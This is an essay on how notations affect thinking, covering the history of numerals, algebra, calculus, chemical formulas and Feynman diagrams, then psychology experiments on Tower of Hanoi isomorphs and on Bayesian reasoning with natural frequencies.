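If people rarely calculated with Roman numerals, it is less obvious why Europe gave them up. Chrisomalis (2004) argued that most number systems were used only to record and communicate, so it makes no sense to judge them by how well they compute. In a later interview with Laughlin, in *Re-counting the Cognitive History of Numerals*, he pointed out that Arabic numerals had been in Europe for about 500 years before they replaced Roman ones for most purposes. The change came in the 15th and 16th centuries, along with printing, wider literacy and the growth of trade. He has found no written complaint that Roman numerals were inefficient until the late 17th century, after Arabic numerals had largely replaced them.

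The order of events supports him, since many Europeans learned to write Arabic numerals but went on calculating with counters. According to World History Commons, pen-and-paper arithmetic became widespread outside Spain and Italy only in the 17th and 18th centuries, and the British Exchequer kept its counting board until the 1790s. If easier arithmetic had been the main attraction, people would presumably have adopted it together with the numerals. Spain and Italy adopted the new arithmetic much earlier, so ease of calculation may have mattered more there.

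Chrisomalis also thinks that people choose a notation partly because others use it. Someone who writes in a rare system can communicate with fewer people, which protects common systems and speeds up a change once it is under way. Schlimm, in *Mathematical Notations*, makes a similar point with the QWERTY keyboard, which has outlived the typewriters it was designed for even though people have proposed more efficient layouts. A review of Chrisomalis's book *Reckonings* objects that he overlooks established theories of how innovations spread. It adds that the data on why any number system rose or fell are sparse, so every explanation is partly guesswork, which must include the popular one about better arithmetic.

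In 2004, Chrisomalis argued that place value suits administrative and scientific institutions, and that it spread because societies with such institutions came to dominate others. This is closer to the popular story than it sounds, since it still gives place value an advantage at certain jobs. One of those jobs is checking calculations. A person moving counters erases each intermediate result to produce the next, so someone who doubts the answer has to redo the whole sum. With pen and paper, a teacher or supervisor can find the line that went wrong.

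## Historical cases from algebra to Feynman diagrams

In *An Introduction to Mathematics*, the philosopher Whitehead (1911) used the example of Arabic numerals to argue that a good notation relieves the brain of unnecessary work and leaves it free for harder problems. He compared deliberate thought to a cavalry charge, which an army can make only a few times and should save for decisive moments. He argued that civilization advances by increasing the number of important things people can do "without thinking about them".

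One of his examples is x + y = y + x. It takes seven marks, while his version without symbols takes 28 words. The reader can also see at a glance that the two sides mirror each other, which is much harder to see in the words.

Kenneth Iverson, who invented the programming language APL, tried to spell out what makes a notation good. Iverson (1979), in *Notation as a Tool of Thought*, lists five properties:

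- It is easy to write down whatever comes up in a problem.
- It is suggestive, meaning that the form of one expression suggests another. In APL, adding up five 2s is +/5⍴2, which makes 10. Changing the + to × multiplies them instead, which makes 32, so repeated addition and repeated multiplication look like two versions of one idea.
- It hides detail that the user doesn't currently need, for example behind a name.
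- It is economical, so a small vocabulary covers many ideas.
- It lends itself to formal proofs.

Whitehead and Iverson both argued from examples that suited them. The history of particular notations gives a better idea of which operations the new marks made easy and what else had to change.

### Algebra

Around 820, the Baghdad mathematician al-Khwarizmi solved quadratic equations entirely in words. One of his problems is to find a square that makes 39 when combined with ten of its own roots. His method has five steps:

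1. Halve the number of roots, which gives five.
2. Multiply this by itself, which gives twenty-five.
3. Add the thirty-nine, which gives sixty-four.
4. Take the root of this, which is eight.
5. Subtract half the number of roots, which leaves three.

So the root is three and the square is nine. The method works for other numbers too, and al-Khwarizmi drew figures to show why. In one, two rectangles five units wide lie along two sides of the unknown square. The three shapes have a total area of 39, and adding a 5-by-5 square in the missing corner makes a larger square of area 64. Its side is 8, so the unknown side is 3. A reader who follows this can use the method, check the answer and explain it without algebraic symbols.

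In the 1590s, François Viète began using letters for the known numbers as well as the unknown one. In modern signs, his version of the problem is A² + 2BA = Z, although he wrote "A quad" for A² and used Latin words for some of the rest. He then replaced A + B with a single letter, E, which turns the equation into E² = Z + B². Only a square root remains. René Descartes's notation of 1637 looks almost modern. For y² = −ay + b², he gave the solution

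y = −½a + √(¼a² + b²)

With a = 10 and b² = 39, this is −5 + √64 = 3.

The formula contains the same five steps as the words but keeps the known numbers visible. Al-Khwarizmi's third step merges 25 and 39 into 64, and a reader who sees only 64 can't tell where it came from. With the formula, a reader can see how the answer depends on a and b, and can put the whole expression into another equation. So the symbols made it easy to work on the method itself, as Viète did when he replaced A + B with E.

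Symbols were only part of the reason algebra advanced. Al-Khwarizmi had six types of equation partly because he did not use negative numbers. A single formula could cover them all only after mathematicians let letters stand for negative numbers, later in the 17th century. They had long resisted such numbers, and *Language as an intellectual tool* (1991) reports that people called them absurd or fictitious. Girolamo Cardano had also published solutions to equations with cubes and fourth powers in 1545, decades before Viète introduced his letter notation. Those equations were harder than any quadratic, so major advances were possible without good symbols.

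### Calculus

Calculus deals with rates of change. Suppose a circular oil slick has a radius r that grows by 2 metres a minute. How fast is its area A growing when the radius is 5 metres? In Gottfried Leibniz's notation, dr/dt is the rate at which r changes with time t, and the chain rule links the rates:

dA/dt = dA/dr × dr/dt

A circle of radius r has area A = πr², so dA/dr = 2πr. If the radius is 5 metres and is growing at 2 metres a minute, the chain rule, dA/dt = dA/dr × dr/dt, gives 2π × 5 × 2, or about 63 square metres a minute. The rule is easy to remember because the two dr's look as if they cancel, like numbers in ordinary fractions.

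Isaac Newton put a dot over a letter to show its rate of change with time. He would have written Ȧ = 2πrṙ, which gives the same answer with fewer marks. The dots are at least as good for problems like this one, and physicists still use them.

But a dot doesn't show what a quantity is changing with respect to. If y depends on u and u depends on x, someone using dots has to write ratios such as ẏ/ẋ. A tenth derivative also takes ten dots, while Leibniz's notation marks the order with a superscript 10.

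Leibniz's notation helps most with integrals, which add up infinitely many tiny pieces. For example, ∫(x² + 1)³ 2x dx looks difficult, but writing u for x² + 1 makes du equal to 2x dx, so the integral becomes ∫u³ du, which is u⁴/4 plus a constant. The user swaps symbols almost mechanically, much as Whitehead described. Newton, by contrast, never settled on one sign for integrals.

The cancelling can also mislead people. If y = u² and u = x², then y = x⁴, and its second derivative is 12x². Someone who extends the chain rule by analogy might multiply the second derivative of y with respect to u, which is 2, by the square of du/dx, which is 4x². The result, 8x², is wrong because it leaves out a term. Suggestivity, the second property on Iverson's list, therefore helps only when the suggestion is true, and users can't determine that from the notation alone.

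The two notations became part of a bitter quarrel over who had invented calculus. The Royal Society sided with Newton in 1712, in a report that Newton largely wrote himself, and British mathematicians mostly kept his dots for another century. In 1812, a group of Cambridge students that included Charles Babbage founded the Analytical Society to bring in Leibniz's notation. Babbage joked that they stood for "D-ism" against the "Dot-age" of the university. He also argued that algebraic signs make reasoning easier by compressing much meaning into a small space, a remark Iverson quotes with approval.

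Newton's dot notation may have held British mathematics back, as is often said, but the quarrel with Leibniz also cut British mathematicians off from the Bernoullis and Leonhard Euler, who were developing calculus on the Continent, and many in Britain preferred geometric proofs. Good mathematics did not depend on Leibniz's notation alone. Brook Taylor and Colin Maclaurin did important work with dots, and in 1797 Joseph-Louis Lagrange introduced a third notation, which writes the rate of change of f as f′.

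### Chemical formulas

In the 1810s, the Swedish chemist Jacob Berzelius began writing compounds with letters and numbers. *How Notations Evolve* (Zhang, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2026) explains that he borrowed from algebra. For example, he treated copper sulfate as CuO + SO₃. The plus sign and brackets carried over well, but multiplication had no clear chemical meaning.

The historian Ursula Klein calls these formulas "paper tools", because chemists used them to work out what might be happening in a reaction as well as to record results. Her main example is Jean-Baptiste Dumas's work in the 1830s on chloral, which forms when chlorine reacts with alcohol. The table gives the composition by weight and the modern formulas of alcohol and chloral. Dumas used different atomic weights, so his formulas had different numbers, but the reasoning is the same.

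| | Carbon | Hydrogen | Chlorine | Oxygen | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 52.1% | 13.1% | 0% | 34.7% | C₂H₆O |
| Chloral | 16.3% | 0.7% | 72.2% | 10.9% | C₂HCl₃O |

In the percentages, everything changes. In the formulas, the carbon and oxygen stay the same, while five hydrogens leave and three chlorines arrive. A chemist can then split the reaction into two stages on paper:

C₂H₆O + Cl₂ → C₂H₄O + 2HCl

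C₂H₄O + 3Cl₂ → C₂HCl₃O + 3HCl

In the second stage, one chlorine replaces each hydrogen that leaves. Dumas generalized this into the idea of substitution, which *Jean-Baptiste Dumas dans les débats théoriques des années 1830-1860* (Gérard, 2002) credits him with pioneering. Berzelius's notation had helped produce the idea, but he rejected it because his own theory made hydrogen electrically positive and chlorine negative, so one should not have been able to replace the other.

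According to Gérard, Dumas also fiercely opposed atomism. Evidently a chemist could do useful work with these formulas without believing that the letters stood for atoms, which is good evidence that a notation can pass the using test while people still disagree about what it means.

The formulas count atoms but don't show how they are arranged. Alcohol and the gas dimethyl ether, for example, are both C₂H₆O. Berzelius distinguished between formulas that followed directly from analysis and those that expressed a chemist's view of how the parts fitted together, and he accepted that the second kind could vary. Later chemists added lines to show which atoms are joined.

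It is hard to say how much of the progress in organic chemistry came from the formulas, because chemists also got better data at about the same time. In 1831, Justus von Liebig introduced a glass apparatus that made measuring carbon much faster and more reliable. But better data alone would have given Dumas only more accurate percentages, and the pattern is hard to see in percentages.

### Feynman diagrams

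By the 1930s, physicists had a theory of how electrons and light interact, quantum electrodynamics, but could barely calculate with it. In this theory, two electrons repel each other by exchanging photons, and physicists have to add up all the ways this can happen. Kaiser (2005), in *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams*, explains that each additional photon multiplies a contribution by roughly 1/137, so the first few terms ought to be enough. But when one of Werner Heisenberg's students tried to include just the first round of corrections, he got hundreds of terms, some of them four or five lines long. Many calculations also gave infinite answers.

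Richard Feynman's solution was to draw each possibility and translate the drawing into mathematics piece by piece. Kaiser gives a simplified version of the rules. An electron line from point x to point y becomes a factor B(x,y), a photon line becomes C(x,y), and each point where they meet becomes eD, where e is the electron's charge. Suppose an electron emits a photon at point 1, gets deflected by an electromagnetic field at point 0, and reabsorbs the photon at point 2. The drawing translates into

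e³ ∫ D B(1,0) D B(0,2) D C(1,2)

The integral adds up the contributions from all possible positions of the points.

Feynman diagrams made it much easier to list every case exactly once. For example, two electrons can exchange two photons in nine ways, and a physicist can check nine small drawings for omissions and repeats far more easily than pages of algebra.

Feynman diagrams also slowed the growth in the number of terms. One diagram covers every order in which its events could happen, while older methods could treat each order as a separate term. Three events have six possible orders, and eight have 40,320. This saving comes from the mathematics behind the lines, so it doesn't require drawing anything. The number of diagrams still grows quickly. An electron deflected by a field requires one diagram at the simplest level, one at the next and seven at the one after that. Tom Kinoshita eventually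 took the calculation as far as 891 diagrams.

Feynman gave a striking example of the time saved in his Nobel lecture. At a physics meeting, people were arguing about Murray Slotnick's calculation of how electrons interact with neutrons. Feynman did the calculation himself in one evening. The next day, Slotnick told him that it had taken six months to solve only the special case in which no momentum passes between the particles, while Feynman's answer held for any amount of momentum.

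This is a single anecdote that Feynman told years later, and it flatters him. The diagrams were only part of his advantage, because he had also spent years on the theory and found simpler ways to do the integrals. The anecdote supports the claim that his whole method was much faster in his hands, but it doesn't show how much the diagrams contributed.

### Learning to use the diagrams

Feynman first presented the diagrams to other physicists in 1948, and the presentation went badly. In a lecture, Kaiser (2020) says Niels Bohr objected that electrons do not follow definite paths. Paul Dirac asked whether the probabilities added up to 1, in technical terms that Feynman did not recognize. Others wanted to know the rules for drawing the diagrams, which Feynman could not yet state clearly.

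Freeman Dyson supplied the rules in two papers in 1949. He also proved that Feynman's method was mathematically equivalent to the algebraic methods of Julian Schwinger and Sin-Itiro Tomonaga. Many physicists still struggled after the rules were published. In 1950, a student and two postdoctoral researchers exchanged letters to work out why they kept getting different answers to the same calculation.

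The diagrams spread mainly through personal teaching. Dyson taught them to fellow researchers at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, who then took jobs elsewhere and taught their own students. Between 1949 and 1954, these researchers and the people they trained submitted more than four-fifths of the *Physical Review* articles that used the diagrams. One member of this network advised a student at the University of Pennsylvania, which had no members, to change his thesis topic or leave graduate school. In the Soviet Union, physicists took up the diagrams in earnest only after face-to-face workshops with Americans resumed in the mid-1950s.

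This seriously qualifies Whitehead's claim. The diagrams could free a physicist's attention only after weeks or months of practice, usually with help. Even trained users made mistakes that nobody noticed for a long time. Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll used the diagrams for a celebrated calculation of the electron's magnetism. Other physicists took eight years to find a series of algebraic errors in it, which affected the result only in the fifth decimal place.

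Physicists also used the diagrams where the original rules did not work. For forces inside the nucleus, each additional exchange multiplies a contribution by a number between about 7 and 57, instead of 1/137. Complicated diagrams therefore matter more than simple ones, and the calculation cannot safely stop at any point. Feynman warned Enrico Fermi not to believe any such calculation. Yet more than half of the early *Physical Review* articles with diagrams were about nuclear physics. Many of these articles reasonably used the diagrams to keep track of which particles took part in a reaction, but a reader could easily mistake such a drawing for a calculation.

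Computers later took over much of the work of evaluating Feynman diagrams. In the early 1950s, a physicist could publish a paper for evaluating a few diagrams by hand. Kaiser (2019) describes programs that can draw and evaluate a thousand simple ones in about five minutes. Strict rules for translating lines into mathematics made the diagrams usable by people and easy to automate.

### Why some notations catch on

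Zhang and colleagues compared the histories of many notations to find out what they have in common. They began with music, dance, chemistry, physics and programming, then added others, including juggling notation and a way of writing sign languages. They found 33 patterns and grouped them into three social stages:

- Invention and incubation: inventors often adapt a notation they already know, as Berzelius did with algebra.
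- Dispersion and divergence: new users change the notation to suit their own work, as nuclear physicists did with Feynman diagrams.
- Institutionalization and sanctification: textbooks, exams, software and committees fix the notation, and changing it becomes expensive. When deaf users of SignWriting asked to write signs from the signer's viewpoint instead of the observer's, the change took more than four years.

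They also found that whether a notation is adopted depends on social power as well as usability. Robert Recorde introduced the equals sign in 1557, and Descartes used a different sign for equality. Mathematicians mostly chose whichever was common nearby, and Leibniz's prestige helped Recorde's sign win. The example is convincing because the two signs do the same job and take about the same effort to write.

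The evidence from physics is less clear. Zhang and colleagues say that Feynman's fame and Princeton's influence helped his diagrams beat similar ones developed in Japan. But the Japanese physicists switched after hearing about Dyson's work, and they may simply have preferred his rules.

Language models could become another source of such power. Zhang and colleagues quote a programmer who now works mainly in Python because the models are better at it. New notations may find few users if AI systems handle them badly, even when people would find them easier.

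A weakness of the comparison is that it mostly covers notations that became well established. If nearly all inventors adapt an older notation, including those whose inventions nobody uses, then adaptation would appear in nearly all the successful cases without explaining why they succeeded.

### A notation that failed

Gottlob Frege's logical notation of 1879 is a useful counterexample. Frege wrote formulas in two dimensions, with conditions below the conclusion that depends on them. His version of "if A, then if B, then C" looks roughly like this:

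```
├──┬──┬── C
   │  └── B
   └───── A
```

Logicians now write A → (B → C). Frege's notation expresses this without brackets and always puts the conclusion at the top, where it is easy to find. A reader can swap the bottom two letters, which are the conditions, without changing the meaning. The notation does well on several of Iverson's properties, particularly suitability for proofs, which was its purpose.

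Hardly anyone adopted Gottlob Frege's two-dimensional notation for logic. Ernst Schröder, reviewing it in 1880, complained that it wasted space, and printers found it awkward to set. Frege answered such complaints by saying that the typesetter's convenience was not the highest good. Logicians instead took up one-line notations from Giuseppe Peano and Bertrand Russell.

But they kept Frege's ideas, including his treatment of "all" and "some", which became the basis of modern logic. So an important idea can succeed even if its original notation fails. Frege's case also shows that a notation's good properties on the page are not enough to predict whether people will adopt it, though it can't show whether the main obstacle was the space the notation took up, the difficulty of printing it or the lack of influential supporters.

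### Separating the marks from everything else

Historians rarely write much about failed notations like Frege's, so it is hard to know how often a well-designed notation disappears. Even when a notation succeeded, its effect is hard to separate from other changes that usually happened at the same time. Printing spread identical copies of Descartes's symbols across Europe while mathematicians were changing their minds about negative numbers. Feynman's diagrams arrived just after new measurements had given physicists precise results to explain, and while Princeton was rapidly expanding the postdoctoral positions through which the diagrams spread.

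Of these cases, the physics one comes closest to a fair comparison, because Dyson proved that Schwinger's algebra and Feynman's diagrams give the same results. Physicists could use either, and many chose diagrams. However, more than 80% of the early authors who used diagrams were students or postdoctoral researchers, and older physicists mostly kept their existing methods. Younger physicists had less to unlearn, so their choice is weak evidence of how much the diagrams would have helped someone already fluent in the algebra.

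## Experiments with puzzles whose rules are written down or built in

Psychologists can present the same puzzle in several forms and compare how long people take to solve each one. Historians can't run a comparable experiment by giving the physicists of the 1950s a different notation. Much of the puzzle research uses the Tower of Hanoi. Three disks of different sizes sit on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom, and the solver has to move the whole stack to another peg. The rules allow 27 arrangements of the disks, and the shortest solution takes seven moves.

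In the 1970s, John Hayes and Herbert Simon wrote puzzles about three monsters and three globes with the same structure as the Tower of Hanoi. In one version, the monsters pass globes to each other, so the globes correspond to disks and the monsters to pegs. In the other, the monsters change the sizes of their globes, so the monsters correspond to disks and the three sizes to pegs.

| Tower of Hanoi | Passing globes | Changing globes |
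|---|---|---|
| Move one disk at a time | Pass one globe at a time | Change one globe at a time |
| Take only the top disk from a peg | A monster with two globes may pass only the larger | If two globes are the same size, only the larger monster may change its globe |
| Never put a larger disk on a smaller one | Never pass a globe to a monster holding a larger one | Never change a globe to the size of a larger monster's globe |

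The monster versions reverse the order of sizes without changing the puzzle's structure, yet people found one of them much harder to solve. *Thinking With a Mouse* (Lewis and Spoor, 1993) cites average times from Hayes and Simon of less than two minutes for the tower and half an hour for the globe-changing version.

### Why the monsters take so long

Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985) tested a broader set of isomorphs. The hardest took up to 16 times as long to solve as the easiest, which was the ordinary tower. The length of the shortest solution and the number of possible arrangements were the same in each version, so neither could explain the difference in time.

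Their explanation starts with how people check whether a move is legal. People can quickly compare two globes held by the same monster, but comparing globes held by different monsters takes longer because they have to remember one size while looking at the other. When globes change size, they also have to imagine the new size before comparing. *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) summarizes this explanation and turns it into a computer model.

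These checks explained only part of the 16-fold difference, and the rest came from how people moved through the puzzle. They first wandered slowly, making mistakes, and ended up as far from the goal as they had started. Then, in every version, they rushed to the solution in about the last minute. The wandering mostly lasted longer in the harder versions.

Kotovsky and his colleagues think that people wandered because remembering and applying the rules kept them from planning even two moves ahead, such as clearing a large globe out of the way so that a medium one could take its place. Once they had practised the rules, they could plan such pairs of moves.

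In the model, memory holds about five items. The second rule takes up three items when monsters pass globes and four when they change them, and the third rule takes up four and five. At a load of five, each item has an even chance of dropping out of memory. The third rule for changing globes can therefore fill the simulated solver's memory before it has pictured any globes. When the solver breaks a rule, it has a chance to learn it, and a learned rule takes up only one item.

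The model reproduces the order of difficulty and the final rush, but it was designed to explain these results, so the match is not an independent test. The psychologist John Anderson suggested instead that people can plan, but keep making moves that seem to bring them closer to the goal because doing so takes less effort.

### Letting the objects enforce the rules

Zhang and Norman proposed dividing the rules of a task into internal ones, which people have to memorize, and external ones, which the objects make people follow without being told. In their version of the tower, a waitress has to rearrange three items of different sizes on three plates, using one hand. Three sets of objects gave three isomorphs with the same rules:

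| Rule | Oranges on plates | Rings on poles | Full cups of coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one item at a time | Memorized | Memorized | Memorized |
| Put an item only where it will be the largest | Memorized | Memorized | Built in: a smaller cup set on a larger one would spill the coffee |
| Move only the largest item from a stack or plate | Memorized | Built in: the other rings are trapped underneath | Built in: the other cups have a cup on top |

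In their Experiment 2, 18 students each solved all three versions, in varying orders. They first had to recite the memorized rules twice without a mistake. On average, the students took the most time, made the most moves and broke the most rules with the oranges, and did best with the coffee. The only rules they broke were ones they had memorized.

This is good evidence that the format mattered, since the puzzle stayed the same. But only the difference between oranges and coffee was clear on all three measures. The difference between one built-in rule and two could easily have been due to chance. The result about errors is also less impressive than it sounds, because some errors were physically impossible, such as pulling out a ring from under two others.

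Besides saving memory, the coffee cups may have made a good strategy easier to see. Students solved 16 of the 18 coffee games by getting the smallest cup into place first, but did the equivalent in only 11 games with oranges and 10 with rings. When Zhang and Norman asked students afterwards to state the rules that the cups had enforced, few could, although they had followed those rules while playing.

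Zhang and Norman also report a tenfold difference in solution time in Experiment 1, but this is not purely an effect of format, because the puzzles also differed in their number of rules. The easiest had one rule and could be solved in two moves, while the hardest had three memorized rules and needed at least seven moves. Dividing each time by the minimum number of moves makes the comparison fairer, but people still faced different choices at each step.

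A third experiment suggests that putting information into the objects doesn't always make a puzzle easier. The rules required 36 students to rank three pieces by size, position or colour. Students had to memorize an arbitrary order for the colours, but could see which of two pieces was larger. Size was still not significantly better than colour. Students were faster and made fewer errors with position than with either of the others.

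### The monsters on a computer screen

Lewis and Spoor had 20 students solve the tower and changing-globes puzzles by clicking on objects on a screen, while another six used paper and pencil. The screen version didn't enforce the rules, and students could try an illegal move and take it back. The screen group solved changing globes in about half the time of the paper group, which averaged 42 minutes. On the tower, the screen group was slower and made over 40 moves on average, compared with 10.5 on paper. The gap between the easy puzzle (the tower) and the hard one (changing globes) was therefore much smaller on the screen.

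Lewis and Spoor dispute that memory is the main problem. They argue that people struggle to imagine what a move would do because real objects don't suddenly change size, and that the screen lets them try the move and see the result. They point out that Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon gave some people a physical model with inflatable balloons for globes. The model showed the globes' current sizes, but people who used it still took 19 minutes, compared with 14 for a group without it. The balloons had valves and were slow to operate, while a click takes almost no effort.

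The six students with paper are too few to settle this, especially since they took three times as long as the 14-minute group in the earlier study. But the experiment suggests that the 16-fold difference depends on how easily people can try things out, as well as on the puzzle's wording.

### What practice does to the gap

Most of these experiments gave people a format they had never seen before. Chuah, Zhang and Johnson, in *Distributed Cognition of a Navigational Instrument Display Task*, tested four sets of aircraft instruments that show the same direction and distance in different ways. People did better with some sets than others at first, but their performance appeared to converge with enough practice. The one-page summary gives no figures. The task was simple and calm, and the researchers wondered whether the differences would return under time pressure or a heavy workload, when they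 would matter most to a pilot.

Gunzelmann and Blessing (2000), in *Why Are Some Problems Easy?*, gave 37 people 12 problems on each of three isomorphs, all with the same style of screen. People got faster as they went from one isomorph to the next, except on the ordinary tower, which was probably too easy to leave room for improvement. This narrowed the gap, but the tower was still the easiest overall and passing globes the hardest. Twelve problems per isomorph is very little practice compared with years of reading equations, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gap would persist for experts.

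### When help reduces learning

An interface that enforces the rules may leave its users with no reason to learn them. *Can more help be worse?* (van Nimwegen, van Oostendorp and Tabachneck-Schijf, 2004) tested this with a disguised version of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. The solver has to move five blue and five yellow balls from one box to another, using a dish that holds three balls. Blue balls must never outnumber yellow ones in the dish or either box, unless that container has no yellow balls. For half of the 30 participants, the program greyed out the buttons for illegal moves. The others could click any button and saw a message when a move was not allowed.

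The greyed-out buttons did not make people significantly faster or more successful. After nine puzzles, all 15 people without the buttons picked out the central rule in a multiple-choice question, compared with 9 of the 15 who had them. The two groups judged particular moves about equally well.

*Externalization vs. Internalization*, another report by the three researchers on the same participants, reports how often they reached a dead end where they could only go back. In the last three puzzles, which followed a ten-minute distraction, this happened 7.7 times on average with greyed-out buttons and 1.5 times without. The overall difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

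Eight months later, 14 of the participants came back. Those who had worked without greyed-out buttons solved the old puzzle in an average of 432 seconds, compared with 778 for the others, though with seven people per group this difference was significant only on a one-sided test. Both groups then had eight minutes to solve a version with missionaries and cannibals as many times as they could. The first group solved it 4.1 times on average and the others 1.4 times.

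The error messages complicate the original comparison because they, as well as any extra thinking, may have taught the rules. A follow-up, *The Role of Interface Style in Planning during Problem Solving* (2005), removed them, so an illegal click did nothing. The 32 students also had to work out the rules. Those without greyed-out buttons again learned more, correctly answering an average of 1.95 out of 3 questions about the rules, compared with 1.0 for the others. Telling students to plan carefully reduced wasted moves only in the group without greyed-out buttons, and mainly on the first puzzles. Van Nimwegen and colleagues warn against generalizing from such an unrealistic puzzle. However, van Nimwegen, Burgos and van Oostendorp later found that when people had to organize a conference, they planned more and found smarter solutions with the less helpful interface.

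The largest recent test used the Tower of Hanoi itself. Fansher, Shah and Hélie (2022), in *The effect of mode of presentation on Tower of Hanoi problem solving*, had students attempt a four-disk problem and then a five-disk one, either on a screen or in their heads with only a picture of the starting position. In the first experiment, with 129 usable participants, 93% of those working on the screen finished the five-disk problem within 15 minutes, compared with 63% of those working mentally. But those who finished it mentally used fewer moves, and reported using more subgoals and less trial and error. A larger online experiment had similar results.

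This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a heavy memory load prevents planning. The effect may depend on what people have to remember. Unfamiliar rules may interfere with planning, while having to remember where the disks are may encourage it by making careless moves take more effort. That fits Anderson's explanation better, as do the 40 low-effort clicks in Lewis and Spoor's experiment. Still, more than a third of the people working mentally didn't finish, so removing the screen would be a poor way to help someone who needs an answer.

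### From three disks to science

Puzzles allow a much cleaner comparison than the history of notation does, because the experimenter can change the format while keeping the problem the same, and can either assign people to formats at random or have everyone use every format. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that format causes some of the difference in difficulty. Student volunteers suit these experiments because they haven't spent years getting used to one format.

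The size of the benefit in science is much harder to estimate. A tower with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves in any format, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work. Even a constant-factor gain that made every tower 16 times faster to solve would let people handle only about four more disks in the same time.

Someone who understands the puzzle can explain how to solve a 20-disk tower without making any of its 1,048,575 moves. To move any stack, the solver moves everything except the largest disk to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the rest on top of it. Fansher and colleagues found some evidence that people who started by working mentally were more likely to use strategies like this on the next problem. So the format in which the most people finish a puzzle may not be the one that best helps them understand it.

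Scientists also rarely know all the rules in advance. Zhang and Norman could build two rules into coffee cups because they already knew them, but a physicist studying an unfamiliar force is trying to find the rules. A display can still be useful for keeping track of data and enforcing the known mathematics, but these experiments don't test whether that helps people discover anything new.

These experiments also give little reason to expect that people will notice a puzzle's structure just by working with it. In Gunzelmann and Blessing's study, people solved 36 problems in three versions, all with the same structure as the Tower of Hanoi. Only two of the 37 participants could accurately describe what the versions had in common. *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000) found that practice at passing globes didn't help people with changing them at first, but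 did by the third attempt. How well people could explain a puzzle also had no simple relation to how well they did on the next one.

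## Experiments with probabilities, graphs, animation and interaction

Interpreting a medical test result is closer to real work than moving disks between pegs. People do it much better when given counts of patients instead of percentages, which is one of the most thoroughly replicated effects of format, but most still get the answer wrong even with counts.

### A positive mammogram in two formats

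Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, used a problem about 40-year-old women who go for routine breast cancer screening:

- The probability that a woman has breast cancer is 1%.
- If she has it, the probability of a positive mammogram is 80%.
- If she does not have it, the probability of a positive mammogram is 9.6%.

How likely is a woman with a positive mammogram to have cancer? Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

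(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.078

or 7.8%. When David Eddy tried a problem like this on 100 physicians, 95 of them answered between 70% and 80%.

Natural frequencies are counts that come from following a single group of people. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 have a positive mammogram. Of the 990 women without cancer, 95 also have a positive mammogram. The two formats are informationally equivalent, apart from rounding, but they leave the reader with different amounts of work:

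| Step | With percentages | With counts |
|---|---|---|
| Women without cancer | 100% − 1% = 99% | 990, already in the text |
| Women with cancer and a positive result | 1% × 80% = 0.8% | 8, already in the text |
| Women without cancer but with a positive result | 99% × 9.6% = 9.5% | 95, already in the text |
| All positive results | 0.8% + 9.5% = 10.3% | 8 + 95 = 103 |
| Share of these who have cancer | 0.8 ÷ 10.3 = 7.8% | 8 out of 103 |

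Using counts removes three of the five steps, and the last one needs no division if "8 out of 103" is an acceptable answer. But someone must first count the patients or multiply 990 by 9.6%. Clinical leaflets commonly give percentages, so a doctor often has to convert them to counts.

Rewording probabilities as shares of a group, such as "80% of women with breast cancer", doesn't help on its own. In a second study by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 15 students solved about 11% of the problems worded this way, compared with 12% of those that used probabilities. Both versions require the same multiplications.

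### Why most people still fail

In the main experiment, 60 students who did not know Bayes' theorem worked on 15 problems, each in two versions a week apart. An answer counted as correct only if it was right to within rounding and the written working showed a valid method. The students solved 16% of the problems when the information was given as percentages and 46% when it was given as counts.

Shorter versions gave only the two numbers needed for the answer. For the mammogram problem, these were the share of women with a positive result (10.3%, or 103 out of 1,000) and the share with both cancer and a positive result (0.8%, or 8 out of 1,000). Success rose to 28% with percentages and 50% with counts. Since half of the answers were wrong even when solvers only had to copy two numbers from the page, arithmetic can't be the whole difficulty. People also have to recognize which group the question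 is about.

Later studies found lower success rates on average. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) combined 90 results from 30 papers and confirmed that people do better with counts than with percentages. In the full meta-analysis, published in 2017, an average of 4% of people answered correctly with percentages and 24% with counts, so about three-quarters still failed even with counts.

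Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that some of these failures occur because people turn the counts back into probabilities before calculating. They gave 180 university students, most of them training to teach mathematics, one problem in each format. The students converted the counts in 49% of the problems that used them. On a problem about heroin addiction, 61% of those who kept the counts were right, compared with 9% of those who converted them.

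The students chose their own method, so better students might have been more likely to keep the counts. That doesn't seem to be the main explanation, because the group with the strongest mathematical training converted the counts about as often as the others. Weber and colleagues attribute this to habit, since German schools mostly teach students to calculate with probabilities. A familiar notation can evidently keep people from using an easier one that is already on the page.

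Some people have trouble with numbers in any format. In *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, Chapman and Liu (2009) tested 342 students and found that stating probabilities as counts mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. According to the review *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, success also drops sharply when a problem needs more than one operation, even if each is just adding or subtracting whole numbers.

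Some reported benefits may also be overstated. Pighin et al. (2016) argued that one study had scored common mistakes as correct. For example, its scoring would have accepted people with both the disease and a positive test as a proportion of the whole population, instead of as a proportion of those who tested positive. The strict scoring in the 1995 experiment avoids this problem.

### Counts or visible subsets

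Psychologists agree that natural frequencies help but have disagreed for decades about why. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage suggested that human minds evolved to learn from counts, because people experienced events one at a time long before anyone invented percentages. Their critics argue that counts help because they make nested sets visible, so the reader can see that the 8 women are among the 10 with cancer, who are among the 1,000.

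*Solving probabilistic and statistical problems* (Girotto and Gonzalez, 2001) tested people on a problem that described one person's chances instead of the number of people in a group. The person had 4 chances out of 100 of having an infection. The test would be positive in 3 of those 4 chances and in 12 of the other 96. The correct answer for the chance of infection after a positive test is therefore 3 out of 15.

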